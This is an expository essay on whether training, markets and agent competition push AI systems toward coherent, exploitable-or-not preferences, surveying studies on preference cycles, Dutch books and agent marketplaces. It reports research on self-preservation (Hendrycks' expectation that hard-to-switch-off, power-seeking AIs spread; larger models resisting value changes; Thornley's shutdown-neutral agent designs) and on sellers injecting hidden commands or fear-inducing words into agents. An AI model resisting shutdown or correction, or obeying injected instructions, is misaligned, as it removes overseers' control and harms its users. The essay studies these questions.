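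Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. He expects selection to be quick, because millions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime. Selection could act in three places.

| Where selection acts | What it favours | How fast | When it favours coherence |
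|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Answers and actions that score well | Thousands of adjustments in one training run | When contradictions lower the score |
| Developers' and buyers' choices | Models that seem useful for their price | With each new release | When someone notices what contradictions cost |
| Dealings between agents | Agents that end up with more money | With each trade, if agents keep what they earn | When contradictions lose money |

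Hendrycks lists traits he expects to spread, including being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and seeking power. Coherence isn't on the list, though it could help with several of these traits.

### What training rewards

Learning to predict text can make a model incoherent. Suppose 60 percent of English texts that discuss a claim accept it, but only 40 percent of French texts do. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in English and 0.4 in French. A trader can sell it a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents in English, buy the same bet back for 40 cents in French, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a general proof that such a model is open to Dutch books despite predicting text perfectly.

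Training a model to make accurate forecasts discourages it from making contradictory ones. Suppose a model gives rain a 60 percent chance and no rain a 60 percent chance, and training penalizes the squared error of each forecast. The total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If the model had said 50 percent for both, the penalty would be 0.50 in either case, so removing the contradiction this way lowers the penalty whatever the weather. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues that fits this reasoning. They rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly, and its forecasts contradicted each other less, although the reward didn't depend on consistency.

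Human feedback puts less clear pressure on a model to maximize expected utility. Suppose three people rate answers A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A developer who trained a model directly on these votes would teach it these cyclic preferences. Developers commonly turn such votes into a single score for each answer, and scores can't form a cycle. But the model may still contradict itself on questions that weren't in its training.

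Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews suggests asking a model for many related probabilities, calculating the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, and using that profit as a penalty. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. He stresses that a model that incurs no penalty could still have terrible beliefs and goals. Penalizing every departure from expected utility would also train away ambiguity aversion, which some people might want a cautious system to have.

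### What developers and buyers notice

A model's mistakes usually cost its user money, so they reduce the model's market share only if users notice and switch. Suppose an assistant spends $3,000 a year for a customer and wastes 0.5 percent of it, or $15, through inconsistent choices. If it also finds prices 5 percent lower than a perfectly consistent rival does, it saves her $150. She is better off with the inconsistent assistant and may never notice the $15 loss.

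AI Impacts points out that developers already want a model to share their preferences, so it isn't clear that coherence gives them any further reason to fix one that makes bad choices. If the developers' own preferences are fairly coherent, a model that adopts them will be fairly coherent too.

Even developers who work hard to make their systems capable have little to gain from removing exploitable preferences unless someone would otherwise exploit them. A swindler who can't run a money pump can still lie about a product or hide a fee, so the same effort might save users more if spent on detecting fraud. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, like the three raters, and many of them survive in very competitive industries.

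An AI that helped design its successor might not want to make it more consistent than itself. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it would have to change at least one of these preferences to make its successor consistent. A successor that preferred A to C, for example, would pay to give up C and get A, and the original AI would regard that as paying to make things worse.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

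In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two situations at a time from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election.

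The models' answers matched their estimated utilities less closely on open-ended questions. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

Larger models were also less consistent over time in one respect, because their choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve more closely. For example, an agent with such a curve might divide the value of a sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. It would prefer $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later, it would prefer $1,000 at once to $1,080 in a month, so it would abandon its plan, as Naif does.

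Several later papers question how much coherence these methods show. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This procedure records a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, even though a seller could get it to choose any option by listing that option first. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from Quora. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60. On a set of work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The paper still argues for using the figures for all 20 models, because it counts cycles regardless of their cause.

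Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a model in which each option has one average utility and any contradictions are random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption. Under the model, an AI that picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. In nearly every case, the AIs violated this condition too often and by too much to fit the model, as a committee might if its members had different rankings. Andrews adds that stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues in 2026 found substantial incoherence, and he considers the strength of the original finding contested.

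*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned at length before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered straight away. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, accepted a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum. It also weighted probabilities almost in proportion to their size. An agent that does both doesn't make the choices in the Allais paradox.

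The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This looks like ambiguity aversion, but an EU agent would make the same choice if it thought the unknown chance was below 50 percent. To rule out that explanation, an experimenter has to offer bets on both colours, as Ellsberg did.

Tak and colleagues also changed the model's preferences with a few words. When they told it to feel mild fear, it refused every gamble. A trading partner who slipped such words into an agent's instructions could make it turn down profitable deals, no matter how coherent its preferences were before.

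Older results may not hold for current models, because models have changed so much. Andrews reports that in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on the same consistency index where the Dutch adults averaged 0.881. But the tests involved only two goods and few budgets, and more varied problems could have revealed more contradictions. As of August 2026, Andrews could find no test of language models like the one that nearly all the American adults failed, which checked whether portfolio choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

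### How much could a bookmaker win?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share price was to rise or fall by various amounts the next day. One model put the probability of a small fall at 40 percent, a small rise at 38.33 percent, and one or the other at 81.67 percent. The last figure should have been 78.33 percent, the sum of the other two. A trader could buy $1 bets on the two separate events for 78.33 cents, sell a $1 bet on the combination for 81.67 cents, and keep the difference.

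Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest such profit per dollar of bets, counting all the bets at face value. It averaged 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less between models. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that coherence improved their accuracy, since better training could improve both.

Irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold, and adding a real news headline about the company also increased it. A trader who controlled the wording could therefore look for versions that produced contradictions. But Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the models couldn't see their earlier answers. An agent that kept a list of its own prices might contradict itself less. Nobody traded at these prices, so as with the supermarket shoppers, the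 figures measure how much money someone could have taken.

A model can also lose money when its forecasts at different times contradict each other. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a model whose present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it predicts it will make after learning more. If D is the largest gap between the probabilities that the present forecast and this average give to the same event, the most a trader can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9 percent when D is 0.1.

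### When agents trade with each other

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how AI agents perform as buyers and sellers. Some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and others sold on behalf of businesses. An order was worth twice the average price of the requested items to a customer if it met all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. So if she wanted outdoor seating and her assistant paid $10 for a meal at a restaurant without it, she lost the full $10.

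When a perfect search tool gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. All of them strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a seller's speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as the quality of its offer. These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may search better.

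A coherent agent can take the first offer it gets, even though doing so can look like a violation of the axioms. Suppose two restaurants offer the same suitable meal, one for $12 and the other for $9. An assistant that always takes the first offer buys whichever arrives first, so we can't infer a fixed ranking of the two from its choices. A coherent agent would do the same if it believed that no better offer was coming or that waiting wasn't worthwhile. In that case, the assistant's mistake is a false belief about the market, and the customer loses $3 through poor search when the $12 offer arrives first.

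Other losses had even less to do with coherence. One weak model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much. Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sellers could influence assistants with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to buy. An assistant that believes a fake award is gullible, but its preferences may still be consistent. The distinction is less clear for nudges, which change only how options appear. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that language models are more susceptible to nudges than people are, and an agent that a nudge can sway may choose differently between the same two products on different days.

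Agents can also lose money without violating any EU axiom. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted and refused contracts roughly as an EU agent would, given their own estimates of their chances of success. An agent that chooses this way but overestimates its chances can accept contracts that lose money on average.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of coherence on how AI agents fare against each other. To do so, an experimenter could run two copies of the same model with the same information and budget, and use a program to correct contradictions in one copy's prices and choices before that copy acts. Both copies would trade with the same partners and reinvest their earnings. Without such an experiment, we can't tell how much of a losing agent's disadvantage comes from incoherence and how much from weak bargaining, gullibility or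 poor information. The marketplace experiment measured customers' gains but didn't let successful assistants grow at the expense of others.

### Copies and patches

Companies can run millions of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Suppose a dealer spends $20,000 to find a series of offers that takes 5 cents a day from a shopping assistant. If a million copies are in use, he can make $50,000 a day. He could never profit this way from a million people with different inconsistencies, because studying each person would cost far more than he could take from them.

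AI systems that share a flaw also suffer losses from it at the same time. Hendrycks compares variety among AI systems to planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole crop. AI systems may vary less than you would expect from the number of companies. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, probably because their training data overlapped, so one exploit might work on several companies' models.

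Selection is also weaker when models are similar. Hendrycks cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If every leading model had the same inconsistency, none would lose market share to the others because of it.

But copies of a model don't always behave alike, because users give them different instructions. Andrews reports a 2025 finding that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, made its spending choices much less consistent. A dealer's offers might therefore work on only some copies.

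Developers can also repair every copy at once. Hendrycks describes how web browsers evolve through weekly fixes. If the assistant's developer notices the dealer's scheme after three days and corrects the flaw, the dealer has made $130,000 after his costs, but each customer has lost only 15 cents. Few customers would switch assistants over that, so the flaw disappears without the model losing market share. The people in the preference-reversal experiments also became more consistent by learning, but each had to lose money first, whereas one customer's complaint about an AI can lead to a repair for everyone.

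Flaws may last longer when nobody openly exploits them. If an AI assistant books a slightly worse hotel whenever the options are listed in a certain order, no trader is making profits that would reveal the problem, and customers may not suspect that they could have done better.

### Agents that can't rank being switched off

Some designers want to build agents that violate the completeness axiom. Thornley, who argued that there are no coherence theorems, has proposed agents that prefer one plan to another only if both keep them running for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers a one-week plan that earns $200 to one that earns $100, but it has no preference between either of these and any two-week plan. It also won't give up anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely, so it has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

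This could cost its owner money. Suppose the agent runs an online shop and is equally likely to run for one week, earning $100, or two weeks, earning $250. For $10, it could prevent most accidental shutdowns and raise the chance of a second week to 90 percent. An agent that maximized expected earnings would pay the $10 and earn $225 on average after paying it. Thornley's agent wouldn't pay, and would earn $175 on average. The owner can get the same $225 average by paying the $10 himself, if he knows about the danger. He will find this harder if the agent understands its surroundings better than he does.

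Hendrycks argues that people will more often deactivate a system that is easy to switch off than one that is built into their daily work, so the second kind will tend to spread. But buyers may refuse to give important work to an agent that resists being switched off. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much control buyers demand and how often they notice that an agent resists, and so far there is no market evidence either way.

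An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. But it has to remember what it turned down, and a model that starts each session afresh won't remember choices from earlier sessions. The developer would need to keep a record that every session could read.

Ordinary training could also remove the incompleteness. If an agent earns reward for every hour of useful work, training teaches it to prefer longer runs. To prevent this, Thornley and his collaborators have proposed a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats the same running time. In a simplified version, a well-done task earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier task on which the agent chose the same running time. Over four tasks, an agent that always chooses long runs earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 points, while one that alternates between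 short and long runs earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. A buyer could undo this training by retraining the agent to maximize total profit.

Larger models may already be moving towards completeness. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively across a wide range of options and were less willing to have their values changed. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that two options were incomparable. An even split could mean indifference or incomparability. A better test would slightly improve one option and check whether the model then chose it every time, as an indifferent model would. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) raises a similar problem for tests of independence. It notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's choices by incomplete preferences rather than a violation of independence.

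Competition might change AI agents' goals as well as how consistently they pursue them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might alter its own utility function to bargain better, make more credible threats and resist blackmail. They suggest that such systems might end up with almost the same utility function in very competitive environments. But Thornley's agent may already be well protected against one kind of blackmail. A rival could threaten to have a shop-running agent switched off after the first week unless it pays $50. An agent that maximizes earnings will pay to protect the $150 it expects from the second week. Thornley's agent won't, so a rival who knows this has nothing to gain from the threat.
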